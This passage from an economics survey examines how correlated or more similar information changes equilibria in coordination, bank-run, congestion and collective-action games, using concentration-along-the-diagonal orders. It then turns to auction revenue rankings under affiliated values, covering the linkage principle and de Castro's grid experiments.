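(1 − r)·(own type) + r·(the other's expected action).

Actions are complements if r is positive and substitutes if it is negative. A player of type t expects the other's type to be ρt. If the other's action is always b times the other's type, the best reply is (1 − r)t + rbρt, which is also proportional to t. In equilibrium the two slopes agree, so b = (1 − r) + rρb, and

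b = (1 − r)/(1 − rρ).

| ρ | Slope under complements (r = 0.5) | Slope under substitutes (r = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under complements, a player with a high type chooses a more moderate action when ρ is low, because the other player will probably take an average action. When ρ is higher, the other player is more likely to take a high action too, so the player responds more strongly to their own type. Under substitutes, a higher ρ instead gives a player with a high type a reason to choose a lower action.

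The formula uses only the conditional mean of the other player's type, so it also applies to the shared-signal example, with k in place of ρ and actions measured relative to the mean type of 1. At r = 0.5, the slope rises from 0.53 at k = 0.1 to 0.63 at k = 0.4. When players choose between two actions, correlation is not enough to predict the effect, because the choice depends on the probability that the other player's type lies in a particular range, and a higher correlation can lower that probability.

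### A bank run that more correlation prevents

Two depositors each have a low, middle or high type (0, 1 or 2) with equal probability. Running pays 0. Staying pays the three types −0.5, 0.6 and 1.5 respectively, minus 1 if the other depositor runs. Low types therefore always run and high types always stay, while a middle type runs if the other depositor runs with probability at least 0.6. The game has two possible symmetric pure-strategy equilibria: a large run, in which low and middle types run, and a small run, in which only low types do.

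Two elementary transformations of size 1/27, applied to independent types, each take 1/27 from the middle cell. The table shows this in 27ths.

| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 3 | 3 → 4 | 3 → 2 |
| X₁ = 1 | 3 → 4 | 3 → 1 | 3 → 4 |
| X₁ = 2 | 3 → 2 | 3 → 4 | 3 |

The new distribution ranks higher in the supermodular order and has a higher correlation. It also makes the large run impossible. The next table compares it with the independent types and the shared-signal example.

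| | Independent | After the transformations | Shared signal, k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Middle type's belief that the other is low, middle, high | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4/9, 1/9, 4/9 | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 |
| Middle type's belief that the other runs in a large run | 2/3 | 5/9 | 4/5 |
| Middle type's belief that the other runs in a small run | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/5 |
| Is the large run an equilibrium? | Yes | No | Yes |
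| Is the small run an equilibrium? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Largest expected number of runners | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The outcomes differ because of where the extra dependence lies, not its size. The shared-signal example with k = 1/9 also has a correlation of 0.11, but it raises the middle type's belief in a large run from 0.67 to 0.70. The two transformations make low types more confident that the other player will run, from 2/3 to 7/9, but low types run anyway. Only the middle type's decision can change, and the transformations make this type less confident.

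In the original version of the example, by Basak and colleagues, the bank's health is an unknown state common to both depositors, and their signals become more correlated only when that health is middling. The large run disappears once the transformations exceed a certain size, but the small run persists over a further range of sizes.

### Concentration along the diagonal

Basak and colleagues therefore rank information structures by the beliefs of each type. They consider finitely many signals and distributions that are symmetric across players. Among distributions with the same marginals, one ranks above another in concentration along the diagonal (CAD) if, for any signal s, a player with signal s thinks any given other player is at least as likely to have s under the first distribution as under the second, and no more likely to have each different signal. The transformations in the bank-run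 example fail this test because they lower the middle type's probability of meeting another middle type from 1/3 to 1/9.

Margaret Meyer introduced an order equivalent to CAD in 1990. For two players, moving up this order means applying a sequence of elementary transformations, each of which shifts probability from the cells (s, s′) and (s′, s) to the diagonal cells (s, s) and (s′, s′). Raising k in the shared-signal example applies such transformations, so CAD ranks any two values of k.

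Equivalently, CAD requires that, for every set K of signals containing a player's own, the player think it at least as likely as before that another player's signal is in K. This follows from the first definition because every signal outside K differs from the player's own and so becomes no more likely. Conversely, for any signal s′ other than the player's own, taking K to be every signal except s′ shows that s′ becomes no more likely. Two related orders change which sets are considered, or how the comparison treats several opponents.

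| Order | What must rise for a player with signal s |
|---|---|
| CAD | The probability that another player's signal is in K, for every set K containing s |
| Contour-set CAD | The same probability, for every interval K containing s |
| Strong CAD | The number of other players with signals in K, by first-order stochastic dominance, for every set K containing s |

The name "contour-set" comes from an equivalent definition that uses only sets of the form "at least ŝ" or "at most ŝ". A player who thinks both tails outside an interval are less likely must think the interval itself is more likely.

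Contour-set CAD allows probability to move closer to a player's own signal without moving onto it. Suppose there are four signals, and add ε to the cells (1,1), (2,3), (3,2) and (4,4) while subtracting ε from (1,3), (2,4), (3,1) and (4,2). A player with signal 2 now thinks the other player is more likely to have signal 3 and less likely to have signal 4. Every interval containing 2 is at least as likely as before, but CAD fails because the probability of signal 3, which differs from the player's own, has risen.

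Strong CAD matters only with three or more players, because with one opponent the number of others in K is either 0 or 1. In the section on three or more variables, the distribution F ranks above G in CAD but not in strong CAD, because a player with signal 1 thinks it less likely under F than under G that both others have signal 1.

### Why the set of equilibria grows

Consider games in which each player either acts or does not, and the gain from acting is

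α(s) + β(s)·h(A),

where s is the player's own type, A is the number of other players who act, β(s) is never negative, and h is affine and increasing, meaning a rising straight line. In the bank-run game, acting means running, and the gain is A minus the value of staying when the other stays. Basak and colleagues prove that the following statements about two information structures F and G with the same marginals are equivalent:

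- F ranks above G in CAD.
- In every such game, every symmetric pure equilibrium under G is also an equilibrium under F.
- In every such game, the largest share of types that act in any symmetric pure equilibrium is at least as high under F as under G.
- In every such game, the smallest such share is at least as low under F as under G.

Suppose that in equilibrium the types in a set K act and the others do not. Because h is affine, a player's gain depends on the others only through the expected number who act, which is the number of other players times the probability that each has a type in K. A move up the CAD order raises this probability for types in K, so they still want to act. It lowers the probability for types outside K, so they still do not want to act, and the equilibrium survives. The share of players who act under a given strategy depends only on the marginals. So if no equilibrium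 disappears, the largest equilibrium share can't fall and the smallest can't rise.

The converse is proved by constructing a game. If F does not rank above G, some type s* in some set K thinks it less likely under F that another player's type is in K. The payoffs are chosen so that types outside K never act, the other types in K always act, and s* is exactly indifferent under G when all of K acts. Then K is the largest set that acts in equilibrium under G. Under F, s* strictly prefers not to act even if all of K acts, so participation falls. The bank-run example uses the same idea, where K contains the low and middle types, except that the middle type initially strictly prefers to run.

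Suppose the middle type's payoffs in the bank-run game are changed so that it runs if it believes the other player will run with probability at least τ. In the shared-signal example, a large run is an equilibrium if τ is at most (2 + k)/3, and a small run is one if τ is at least (1 − k)/3. An increase in k therefore widens the range of τ for which each is an equilibrium.

| Information structure | Values of τ at which both runs are equilibria |
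|---|---|
| Independent | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| After the two transformations | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| Shared signal, k = 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| Shared signal, k = 1 | 0 to 1 |

The theorem covers only symmetric pure-strategy equilibria, but a related result does not rely on equilibrium. For a two-player investment game of this kind, Basak and colleagues show that any action that is rationalizable for a type remains rationalizable after a move up the CAD order. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated elimination of actions that are not best replies to anything the opponent might still do. After the move, at each round of elimination, types for which the action has survived think it more likely that it has survived for the opponent too.

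When h is increasing but not affine, as when a project needs a minimum number of participants, the result about the set of equilibria assumes strong CAD instead of CAD. The theorem also extends to players who matter to one another to different degrees, if the CAD comparison holds for each pair.

Nothing similar holds in general when there are more than two actions. In the linear game from the start of this section, with r = 0.5 and independent types 0, 1 and 2, the equilibrium actions are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the players always had the same type, each would take an action equal to that type. A diagonal transformation of size 1/27 applied to types 0 and 1 changes the actions to 0.47, 1.03 and 1.5. Type 0's action moves closer to 0, but type 1's action, which had been 1, rises above 1 because type 1 now expects to meet type 0 less often.

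### Cutoff equilibria and unknown states

In most models of bank runs and currency attacks, the payoff depends on a common state θ that players observe only through their signals, so the gain from acting is α(θ) + β(θ)·h(A). Economists usually study cutoff equilibria of these games, in which players act if their signal is high enough. The signals at which players act and those at which they don't then form intervals at opposite ends of the scale, so contour-set CAD is enough. Basak and colleagues prove that if the signals' marginals stay the same in every state, and their joint distribution moves up the contour-set order in every state where it changes, then every cutoff equilibrium remains an equilibrium. If β does not depend on the state, only the joint distribution averaged over states needs to move up.

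The converse also requires that no signal's posterior belief about the state be a weighted combination of the other signals' posteriors, where the weights sum to 1 but may be negative. There must therefore be at least as many states as signals. When payoffs depend only on the state, this condition makes it possible to choose α(θ) so that a player with a given signal is indifferent, players with lower signals prefer not to act, and players with higher signals prefer to act. Type-specific payoffs serve the same purpose in the private-value construction.

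A large literature on these games instead studies new public signals, which also change players' beliefs about the state.

The requirement that no probability move past a player's own signal is very restrictive. If a player with signal s thinks it more likely both that the other's signal is at least s and that it is at most s, she must also think it more likely that the other's signal equals s. When signals are continuous and never coincide, the two probabilities sum to 1, so neither can rise without the other falling.

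Normal pairs fail the test for this reason. With independent signals, a player one standard deviation below the mean assigns probability 0.84 to the other player's signal being higher than their own. This probability is 0.72 at ρ = 0.5 and approaches 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. An equilibrium in which everyone above that signal acts, and which requires this probability to be at least 0.8, exists when signals are independent but not at ρ = 0.5. The same happens in Vives's adoption model in the section on monotone strategies.

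In the linear game, a higher correlation between normal types always strengthens a player's response to their own type if actions are complements. With two actions, a higher correlation can instead remove equilibria, because a player at the cutoff becomes less sure which side of it the other player is on. CAD is therefore better suited to signals that can be identical, such as the same news report, than to separate noisy measurements of one quantity.

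### Relation to the supermodular order

For two players, contour-set CAD implies the supermodular order. For thresholds s ≤ t, the probability that X₁ ≤ s and X₂ ≤ t is the sum, over types x ≤ s, of the probability that X₁ = x times the conditional probability that X₂ ≤ t given X₁ = x. Since x ≤ s ≤ t, contour-set CAD raises every term. The case s > t is the same with the players swapped. The joint distribution function is therefore larger everywhere, which for two variables is equivalent to the supermodular order. The converse fails, as the bank-run example shows.

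Contour-set CAD also resembles the order of Yanagimoto and Okamoto. In their order, for each y, the types that come to think the other player's signal is more likely to be at most y all lie below some cutoff. That cutoff can be anywhere, but contour-set CAD requires it to be y. The bank-run example violates this requirement because the middle type, whose own signal is 1, comes to think the other's signal is less likely to be at most 1.

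For three or more players, neither the supermodular order nor CAD implies the other, as the examples in the section on three or more variables showed. The same is true of the supermodular order and contour-set CAD. CAD compares one pair of players at a time, so it implies that each pair's signals rank higher in the supermodular order, but it doesn't determine how often all the players have high signals together.

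### Which equilibrium the players choose

Basak and colleagues point out that whether a larger set of equilibria is good or bad for a regulator who wants to prevent runs depends on which equilibrium the regulator expects. Suppose the middle type in the bank-run game runs if the other depositor runs with probability at least 0.75. With independent signals, only the small run is an equilibrium. At k = 0.4 a large run is also an equilibrium, so a regulator who fears the worst equilibrium prefers more varied information. If the middle type's threshold is instead 0.25, only the large run is an equilibrium with independent signals, but a small run is also an equilibrium at k = 0.4. A regulator who can steer depositors to the better equilibrium then prefers similar information.

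The same caution applies to the common explanation of the run on Silicon Valley Bank, that depositors were reading the same news. Shared news makes a large run easier to sustain, but it does the same for an outcome in which only the most worried depositors withdraw. To explain the run, we also need to know why depositors ended up in the worse equilibrium.

More similar signals also affect outcomes when strategies stay the same. In a large run, the expected number of runners is 4/3 for every value of k. But the probability that both depositors run rises from 0.44 with independent signals to 0.53 at k = 0.4, while the probability that at least one runs falls from 0.89 to 0.80. If the bank can survive one withdrawal but not two, more similar information makes it more likely to fail.

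### Signals that arrive over several periods

Players often receive several signals before they act, and making the signals more alike in each period may not make the whole sequences more alike. Awaya and Krishna (2025), in *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs*, give an example with two players and two equally likely states, good and bad. Each player receives one signal in each of two periods, then decides whether to invest at cost c. Investing returns 1 if the state is good and the other player also invests, and 0 otherwise. Every signal is bad news in the bad state, and each signal is good news with probability 0.8 in the good state, so one piece of good news proves that the state is good.

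In the good state, the two players' signals in a given period are either independent or positively correlated. The table gives their joint distribution there.

| | Both bad | One good, one bad | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/25 | 8/25 | 16/25 |
| Correlated | 3/25 | 4/25 | 18/25 |

The correlated signals rank higher in CAD within each period, but not over the two periods together. The ranking fails for a player with one good signal and one bad one. With independent signals, the other player has only bad news with probability 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04. With correlated signals, the other player has bad news with probability 0.1 in the period when the first player's signal was good and 0.6 in the period when it was bad, so the probability of only bad news is 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.06. The first player is therefore less confident that the other has any good news, at 0.94 instead of 0.96.

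If c lies between 0.94 and 0.96, independent signals allow an equilibrium in which everyone who knows that the state is good invests, but with correlated signals no one invests in any equilibrium. A player without good news does not invest, because the state is good with probability only 1/26. A player with one piece of good news then does not invest, because the other player invests with probability at most 0.94. A player with two pieces of good news then does not invest either, because the other player also has two with probability only 0.81.

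Awaya and Krishna generalize the example using common p-belief, a condition under which everyone thinks an event has probability above p, everyone thinks with probability above p that this is so, and so on. They allow any number of players, whose signals are good or bad news and are affiliated across players and independent across periods. If good news proves the state good, then after enough periods there is a range of p for which the less correlated signals make the good state common p-belief whenever everyone knows it, while the more correlated signals never do. If good news is only suggestive, the same result also requires that a player with a single piece of good news be surer that the state is good than that the others also have good news.

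The player with one good signal matters because most of their signals are bad. In one period, correlation makes this player more optimistic about the other player. Over many periods, the optimism from the one good signal is small compared with the pessimism from all the bad ones.

| Periods | Probability that the other has good news, independent | Same, correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
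| 2 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.964 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.987 |

Correlation does harm only in a narrow range of costs, though. The range is 0.02 wide after two periods, 0.028 after three and about 0.013 after five. At costs below it, correlation helps: after two periods both players invest in the good state with probability 0.934 if signals are correlated and 0.922 if they are independent. The difference disappears as the number of periods grows without limit, because the state becomes approximately common knowledge (Cripps, Ely, Mailath and Samuelson, 2008). Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Learning Efficiency of Multi-Agent Information Structures*, find that how fast this happens depends only on the marginal signal distributions of the worst-informed player, which are the same in both of Awaya and Krishna's cases.

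These results don't contradict the CAD theorems, which apply to everything a player knows when choosing. Basak and colleagues show that if the complete signals move up the CAD order, the set of signals at which an event about the state is common p-belief can only grow. To apply this to a model of repeated news, a theorist must therefore check CAD for the sequences of reports rather than for each day's reports.

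### Congestion

When actions are substitutes, more similar information has the opposite effect. In a congestion game, such as entry into a small market, a player gains less from acting when more others act, so β is negative. Basak and colleagues prove that one information structure ranks above another in CAD if and only if its set of symmetric pure equilibria is no larger in every congestion game with an affine h. Strong CAD gives the same equivalence for any increasing h. The proof reverses the signs in the argument for coordination games. Types that act expect more others to act, which weakens their incentive to act, while types that do not act expect fewer others to act, which strengthens theirs.

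Suppose two firms draw types from the shared-signal example, and entering a market pays −0.5, 0.7 or 1.5 for types 0, 1 and 2, minus 1 if the other firm also enters. Type 0 stays out, type 2 enters, and type 1 enters if the other firm enters with probability at most 0.7. With independent types, entry by types 1 and 2 is an equilibrium, because type 1 expects the other firm to enter with probability 2/3. At k = 0.4 that probability rises to 0.8, so type 1 would rather stay out. But if type 1 stayed out at both firms, it would expect the other firm to enter with probability only 0.2, so it would want to enter. For the same reason, there is no symmetric pure equilibrium at any k above 0.1.

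Other equilibria take its place. In one, type 1 of each firm enters with probability 5/6 at k = 0.4, which makes type 1 of the other firm indifferent. In another, one firm enters at types 1 and 2 and the other only at type 2. This asymmetric equilibrium does not exist when types are independent, because the firm that enters only at type 2 would then enter at type 1 as well. Greater similarity thus removes a symmetric equilibrium and creates an asymmetric one, but the theorem covers only the removal.

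### Collective action

Protests and other attempts to reach a shared goal combine the two cases. Each participant bears a cost, everyone benefits from success, and success requires enough participants. A companion paper, *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, *American Economic Review*, 2026), shows that more similar information helps when the goal is hard to reach and can hurt when it is easy.

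An example from the 2024 draft of that paper has two colleagues working on a project that is either valuable or worthless. A good signal proves that it is valuable, but a player may get a bad signal about a valuable project. If both work, they complete the project, and if only one works, they complete it with probability q. A valuable completed project is worth 1 to each, and working costs c. When players work only after a good signal, a player with a good signal adds 1 − q to the chance of completion if the other also has one and q if not. The player works if

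(1 − q)·p + q·(1 − p) ≥ c,

where p is the probability that the other also has a good signal. More similar information raises p, which strengthens the incentive if q is below 1/2 and weakens it if q is above 1/2. Let c = 0.5, and suppose each player gets a good signal about a valuable project with probability 0.4.

| | p = 0.4 (independent) | p = 0.6 (more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2 | 0.44, shirks | 0.56, works |
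| q = 0.8 | 0.56, works | 0.44, shirks |

With q = 0.2, a lone worker achieves little, so each player needs to know that the other will join. With q = 0.8, a lone worker usually succeeds, so a player who expects the other to work prefers to free-ride.

The general model has two groups of uncertain size. Each group receives one signal about whether regime change is worthwhile, and regime change succeeds if enough people take part. Let Λ₂ be the probability that one person's participation decides the outcome when both groups take part, and Λ₁ the same probability when only that person's own group does. Basak and colleagues call the environment encouraging if Λ₂ is greater than Λ₁ and discouraging if Λ₂ is less than Λ₁. In an encouraging environment, a move up the CAD order raises the highest expected participation that any pure equilibrium achieves in the state where regime change is worthwhile.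 The move makes people whose signals lead them to take part think it more likely that the other group will too, and therefore that their own participation will be decisive. People whose signals lead them not to take part think the other group less likely to do so, and so are less tempted to join.

In a discouraging environment, greater similarity makes people who take part less likely to be decisive, and the equilibrium may break down. Participation might not fall, however, since a new equilibrium could appear with even more participants. The theorem therefore assumes that every strategy with higher participation already fails to be an equilibrium, for a reason that greater similarity only strengthens. This holds if the existing equilibrium already includes everyone who would be willing to take part when only their own group does.

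Whether an environment encourages or discourages depends on how hard the regime is to topple. If group sizes follow a Poisson distribution with mean N, and a participant needs exactly n others for their own participation to be decisive, then

Λ₂/Λ₁ = [(2N)ⁿ·e^(−2N)] / [Nⁿ·e^(−N)] = 2ⁿ·e^(−N).

The ratio exceeds 1 when n is above N/ln 2, or about 1.44N. If groups average 100 people, the environment is encouraging when n is at least 145.

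Higher participation need not mean more success. When information is more similar, both groups protest together more often, but both also stay at home more often. In the Poisson case with a known threshold and symmetric strategies, Basak and colleagues prove that greater similarity never lowers the highest equilibrium probability of success in an encouraging environment but can lower it in a discouraging one. They infer that strong authoritarian governments gain more from restricting the press, which makes information less similar, while weaker ones that do so may face larger protests. The result assumes that regime change does no harm when it is not worthwhile. In a supplemental appendix, they show that if it does harm in that state, more similar information there has the opposite effects.

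Field evidence on protests is mixed. The 2024 draft cites a study of Russian cities in which protests were larger where people used the same social network, and an experiment in Hong Kong in which learning that others planned to protest made people less likely to go. The theory is consistent with both findings only if the two settings differed in how many people the protesters thought they needed, and neither finding establishes this.

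*Algorithm-Driven Information Similarity and Collective Action* (Khanna and Xia, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects decide whether to pay to report harmful content, which is removed only if enough of them report it. The experiment varies the number of reports required and how similar the subjects' information is, without changing what each subject learns individually. As the theory predicts, more similar information lowered reporting by 17 percentage points when few reports were required and raised it by 34 points when many were.

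The subjects' beliefs fit the theory less well. At every threshold, they overestimated how often their own report would be decisive, and greater similarity changed this estimate in the right direction only at intermediate thresholds. Those were also the only thresholds where higher participation brought more successful removals and higher welfare. At near-unanimous thresholds, greater similarity led subjects to believe wrongly that their reports mattered more, so some of the extra reporting was wasted.

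## Predicting auction revenue when values are dependent

A seller who expects bidders' values to be dependent may want to know which auction format earns the most for a given joint distribution, and how one format's revenue changes as the distribution becomes more dependent. If bidders are symmetric and risk-neutral, affiliation is enough to determine which format earns the most. In a second-price auction with two bidders, the concordance order is enough to determine how revenue changes with dependence.

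In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. A Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, is strategically the same as a first-price auction.

With independent private values, where each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, all four formats earn the expected second-highest value on average. Milgrom and Weber explain this by treating a bid as a choice from a menu that lists an expected payment for each probability of winning. Under independence the menu doesn't depend on the bidder's value, so two formats that always give the object to the highest-value bidder, and charge nothing to a bidder with the lowest possible value, must collect the same amount on average. When values are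 dependent, a bidder's own value gives information about the other bidders' values, so the menu depends on it.

Dependence arises naturally when bidders estimate a common value, such as that of the oil under a tract. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) notes that most real auctions mix private and common values, and Milgrom and Weber's model covers this mixture.

### The linkage principle

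Let X be a bidder's signal and Y the highest signal among the rivals, with distribution function G(y|x) and density g(y|x) given X = x. Let v(x, y) be the expected value of the object to a bidder with signal x when Y = y. With private values, v(x, y) = x. For a given format, let W(z, x) be the expected price that a bidder with signal x pays on winning after bidding as if the signal were z. The bidder's expected payoff is

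∫ v(x, y)·g(y|x) dy − G(z|x)·W(z, x),

where the integral runs over y < z. In equilibrium z = x is optimal. Writing W₁ and W₂ for the derivatives of W in its first and second arguments, the first-order condition is

W₁(x, x) = [g(x|x)/G(x|x)]·[v(x, x) − W(x, x)].

Now compare formats A and B, and let Δ(x) be the difference between the prices that a winner with signal x expects to pay, W^A(x, x) − W^B(x, x). Its slope is the difference in W₁ plus the difference in W₂:

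Δ′(x) = −[g(x|x)/G(x|x)]·Δ(x) + [W₂^A(x, x) − W₂^B(x, x)].

Suppose the lowest type expects to pay the same in both formats and W₂ is at least as large in A. Then Δ starts at zero and cannot become negative, because its slope is nonnegative whenever Δ is negative. The seller therefore earns at least as much in format A from every type of winner.

Under the linkage principle, an auction format raises more revenue if its price is more closely tied to other information that moves with the winner's signal. W₂ measures how strongly the price depends on the winner's true signal when the bid stays fixed.

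### Second-price against first-price auctions

In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so the price does not depend on the true signal once the bid is fixed, and W₂ = 0. In a second-price auction, each bidder bids v(x, x), the value of the object if the strongest rival had the same signal. A winner who bids as type z pays v(Y, Y), where Y is the strongest rival's signal and lies below z. Affiliation makes the distribution of Y, given that Y is below z, shift upward as x rises, so W₂ ≥ 0 and the second-price auction earns at least as much as the first-price auction. Under independence W₂ is zero in both formats, so revenue equivalence holds.

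For example, suppose two bidders have private values T + S₁ and T + S₂, where T, S₁ and S₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. T might be the strength of demand in a market that both serve. The values are affiliated because uniform noise has a log-concave density. For every x, g(x|x)/G(x|x) = 2/x, so a bidder with value x bids 2x/3 in a first-price auction. Expected revenue is therefore two-thirds of the expected highest value, or 7/9 ≈ 0.778. In a second-price auction, it is the expected lowest value, 5/6 ≈ 0.833.

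The revenue difference comes entirely from winners with values above 1. A winner with value 1 expects to pay 0.67 in either format. A winner with value 1.5 pays 1.00 in the first-price auction but expects to pay 1.11 in the second-price auction, because a value of 1.5 rules out any T below 0.5, which makes a low rival value less likely.

### Disclosure and the English auction

If the seller holds information X₀, such as an expert appraisal, that is affiliated with the bidders' signals, publishing it raises the expected price. Let w(x, y; x₀) be the expected value of the object given X = x, Y = y and X₀ = x₀. Without disclosure, a winner whose strongest rival has signal y pays v(y, y), which is the average of w(y, y; X₀) given X = Y = y. With disclosure, the price is w(y, y; X₀) itself. When the winner's signal is x > y, affiliation gives

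E[w(y, y; X₀) | X = y, Y = y] ≤ E[w(y, y; X₀) | X = x, Y = y].

The left side is the price without disclosure, and the right side is the expected price with it. The runner-up bids as if the highest signal were equal to their own, although it is higher. The seller's information is therefore more favorable on average than the runner-up assumed, and publishing it raises the expected bid.

Milgrom and Weber also prove that no other reporting policy does better than always publishing X₀. Suppose the seller reports only a summary, or only good news. The signals are still affiliated given that report, so publishing X₀ as well would raise revenue further. Once X₀ is public, the earlier report adds no information, so bidders behave as if the seller had published X₀ alone. With a reserve price, bad news can drive bidders away, but the result still holds if the seller adjusts the reserve so that the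 same types always take part.

The English auction gains in the same way, because the prices at which bidders drop out reveal their signals to those who remain. The last two bidders therefore know all the lower signals, as if the seller had published them. With private values this information is useless, so the English and second-price auctions earn the same revenue. Revenue is also the same when there are only two bidders, because the English auction ends as soon as one drops out.

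To compare all the formats, suppose three bidders compete for an object worth T to each of them, and each sees only T plus their own error, with T and the errors uniform between 0 and 1 as before. In the English auction, the first bidder to drop out reveals the lowest signal, y₃. The runner-up, with signal y₂, then knows that T is between 0 and 1 and at most y₃. They bid as if the highest signal were also y₂, which would make T at least y₂ − 1, and drop out at the midpoint of the remaining range.

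| Format | Expected revenue | Bidders' total expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.385 | 0.115 |
| Second-price | 0.404 | 0.096 |
| English | 0.425 | 0.075 |
| Any of these after the seller reveals T | 0.500 | 0 |

Bidders here profit only from information that others lack. Milgrom and Weber describe a more extreme case from earlier work on first-price auctions for mineral rights. If two bidders share the same estimate and a third has a worse but independent one, the first two make no profit, but the third may.

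### Which steps use affiliation

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The equation for Δ′ and the conclusion that Δ ≥ 0 | Symmetric, increasing equilibria in both formats, with no condition on dependence |
| An increasing equilibrium in the first-price auction | Affiliation, or the weaker condition discussed under monotone strategies |
| Second-price above first-price | The strongest rival's signal, given that it is below any z, rises with the winner's signal |
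| Publishing X₀ raises revenue | Given the runner-up's signal, X₀ rises with the winner's signal |
| English above second-price | Given the runner-up's signal, the lower signals rise jointly with the winner's signal |

For two bidders with private values, the requirement in the third row is that F(y|x)/f(y|x) does not rise with x, a condition de Castro places between affiliation and rising beliefs in strength. Because f/F is the slope of ln F in y, this condition holds exactly when, for every y < z, the probability that the rival's value is below y, given that it is below z, never rises with x. Affiliation guarantees the requirements in the last two rows, which condition on another bidder's signal, but rising beliefs and association do not.

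The principle also requires risk-neutral bidders. With independent private values, risk aversion makes the first-price auction earn more than the others. With affiliated values, Milgrom and Weber find that either the first-price or the second-price auction can earn more. If bidders' risk aversion doesn't vary with their wealth, the English auction still earns more than the second-price auction, and full disclosure remains the best policy in both. De Castro cites a 1999 example by Motty Perry and Philip Reny in which the ranking reverses when several units are for sale, even though the signals are affiliated.

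Dependence that is common knowledge among the bidders does not affect the ranking. In de Castro's example of a wine auction, everyone knows the vintage and the producer. An outsider who pools the bids sees a strong correlation, but if values are independent once the vintage is known, the standard formats earn the same revenue. In the two-bidder example, announcing T changes the first-price bid to T + S/2 and raises first-price revenue from 0.778 to 0.833, the same as in the second-price auction.

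### When the ranking reverses

For two bidders with private values, de Castro derives the exact difference between second-price revenue R₂ and first-price revenue R₁. A winner in the second-price auction pays the rival's value y. The first-order condition for the first-price bid function b lets us write y as b(y) + b′(y)·F(y|y)/f(y|y). Averaging b(y) over rivals below x and integrating by parts gives the first-price payment minus the integral of b′(y)·F(y|x). With H(y|x) standing for the ratio F(y|x)/f(y|x), the result is

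R₂ − R₁ = 2·∫∫ [H(y|y) − H(y|x)]·b′(y)·f(x, y) dy dx,

where the integral runs over y < x. If H(y|x) never rises with x, the bracket is nonnegative and the second-price auction earns at least as much.

Rising beliefs are not enough for this conclusion. De Castro's counterexample divides the range of values, from 0 to 1, into quarters and spreads probability evenly within each cell. The probabilities below are rescaled to add up to 100%.

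| | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 30.2% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Second | 0.9% | 3.5% | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Third | 1.3% | 5.8% | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Top | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.2% | 14.0% |

Each row's beliefs about the rival dominate those of the row above. But if bidders learn that the rival's value is in the bottom half, a bidder whose own value is in the second quarter gives probability 0.20 to the rival's being in the lowest quarter, while a bidder in the top quarter gives it 0.36. The price in a second-price auction is therefore less closely linked to the winner's value than affiliation would require. Working through the example confirms that the first-price auction has an increasing equilibrium and earns about 0.1% more than the second-price auction, 0.4071 against 0.4066.

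### The grid experiments

To find out how common such reversals are, de Castro used the same kind of random grid densities he used to measure how rare affiliation is. *Grid Distributions to study single object auctions* (de Castro, 2008) describes an exact test for whether a density has a symmetric increasing equilibrium. For a grid with k cells per side, the test takes fewer than 3(k² + k) comparisons, which is fewer than 60 when k = 4. De Castro's 2007 paper applies the method to ten million densities for each grid size and reports (R₂ − R₁)/R₂ for those with such an equilibrium.

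| Cells per side | Mean gap | 5th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5% | −4% | 2% |
| 4 | 8.0% | −3% | 6% |
| 5 | 10.3% | −2% | 8% |
| 7 | 13.4% | 1% | 10% |
| 9 | 15.5% | 4% | 12.5% |

The 2007 paper concludes that the second-price auction earns more on average, even without positive dependence. The 2009 paper concludes that the first-price auction typically earns more. It uses the same design, with four cells per side and ten million draws, but its histogram of the revenue gap peaks at −5%, in favor of the first-price auction, and moves further left on finer grids. De Castro reports a similar pattern when he keeps only positively dependent densities. The two results are incompatible, since only about 5% of the four-cell gaps in the 2007 table lie below −3%.

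The revenue formula suggests that the revenue gap between the two formats is more likely to be positive than negative. On a grid, F(y|x)/f(y|x) depends on x only through the cell that contains x, and it does not depend on x at all when y is in the lowest cell. The gap is therefore always zero with two cells per side. For example, if the density is 1 + r on the two diagonal cells and 1 − r on the others, with r ≥ 0, both formats earn 1/3 + r/12.

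With three cells, the sign of the gap depends only on rivals in the middle cell who face a winner in the top one. If the ratio F/f were higher for the winner than for the middle types, a bidder just above the boundary between the two cells would gain by lowering the bid, and the equilibrium would not exist. So the gap cannot be negative when the equilibrium exists. The same argument applies to neighbouring cells on any grid, so a reversal has to come from bidders at least two cells apart. With four cells, only one such pair can produce a reversal, which is hard to reconcile with a typical gap of −5%. The 2007 figures cannot be entirely right either, because they show a negative 5th percentile for three cells.

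Even if the figures were correct, they would be little use for studying positively dependent values, because 95% of the densities with an equilibrium at four cells per side fail a condition weaker than rising beliefs. Under that condition, raising the threshold that one bidder's value is known to be below makes a low value for the other bidder less likely. The 2007 paper also reports gaps for all densities, with a mean close to zero and a median of −1%. Both averages include auctions where the calculated bids are not an equilibrium, so they do not measure revenue.

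The 2007 paper also compares the effect of dependence with that of risk aversion, using the utility function x^(1−c). At four cells per side, the average advantage of the second-price auction falls from 8.0% at c = 0 to 1.0% at c = 0.3, and at c = 0.4 the first-price auction leads by 1.5%. These figures assume that the densities with an equilibrium for risk-neutral bidders also have one for risk-averse bidders, an assumption de Castro did not test.

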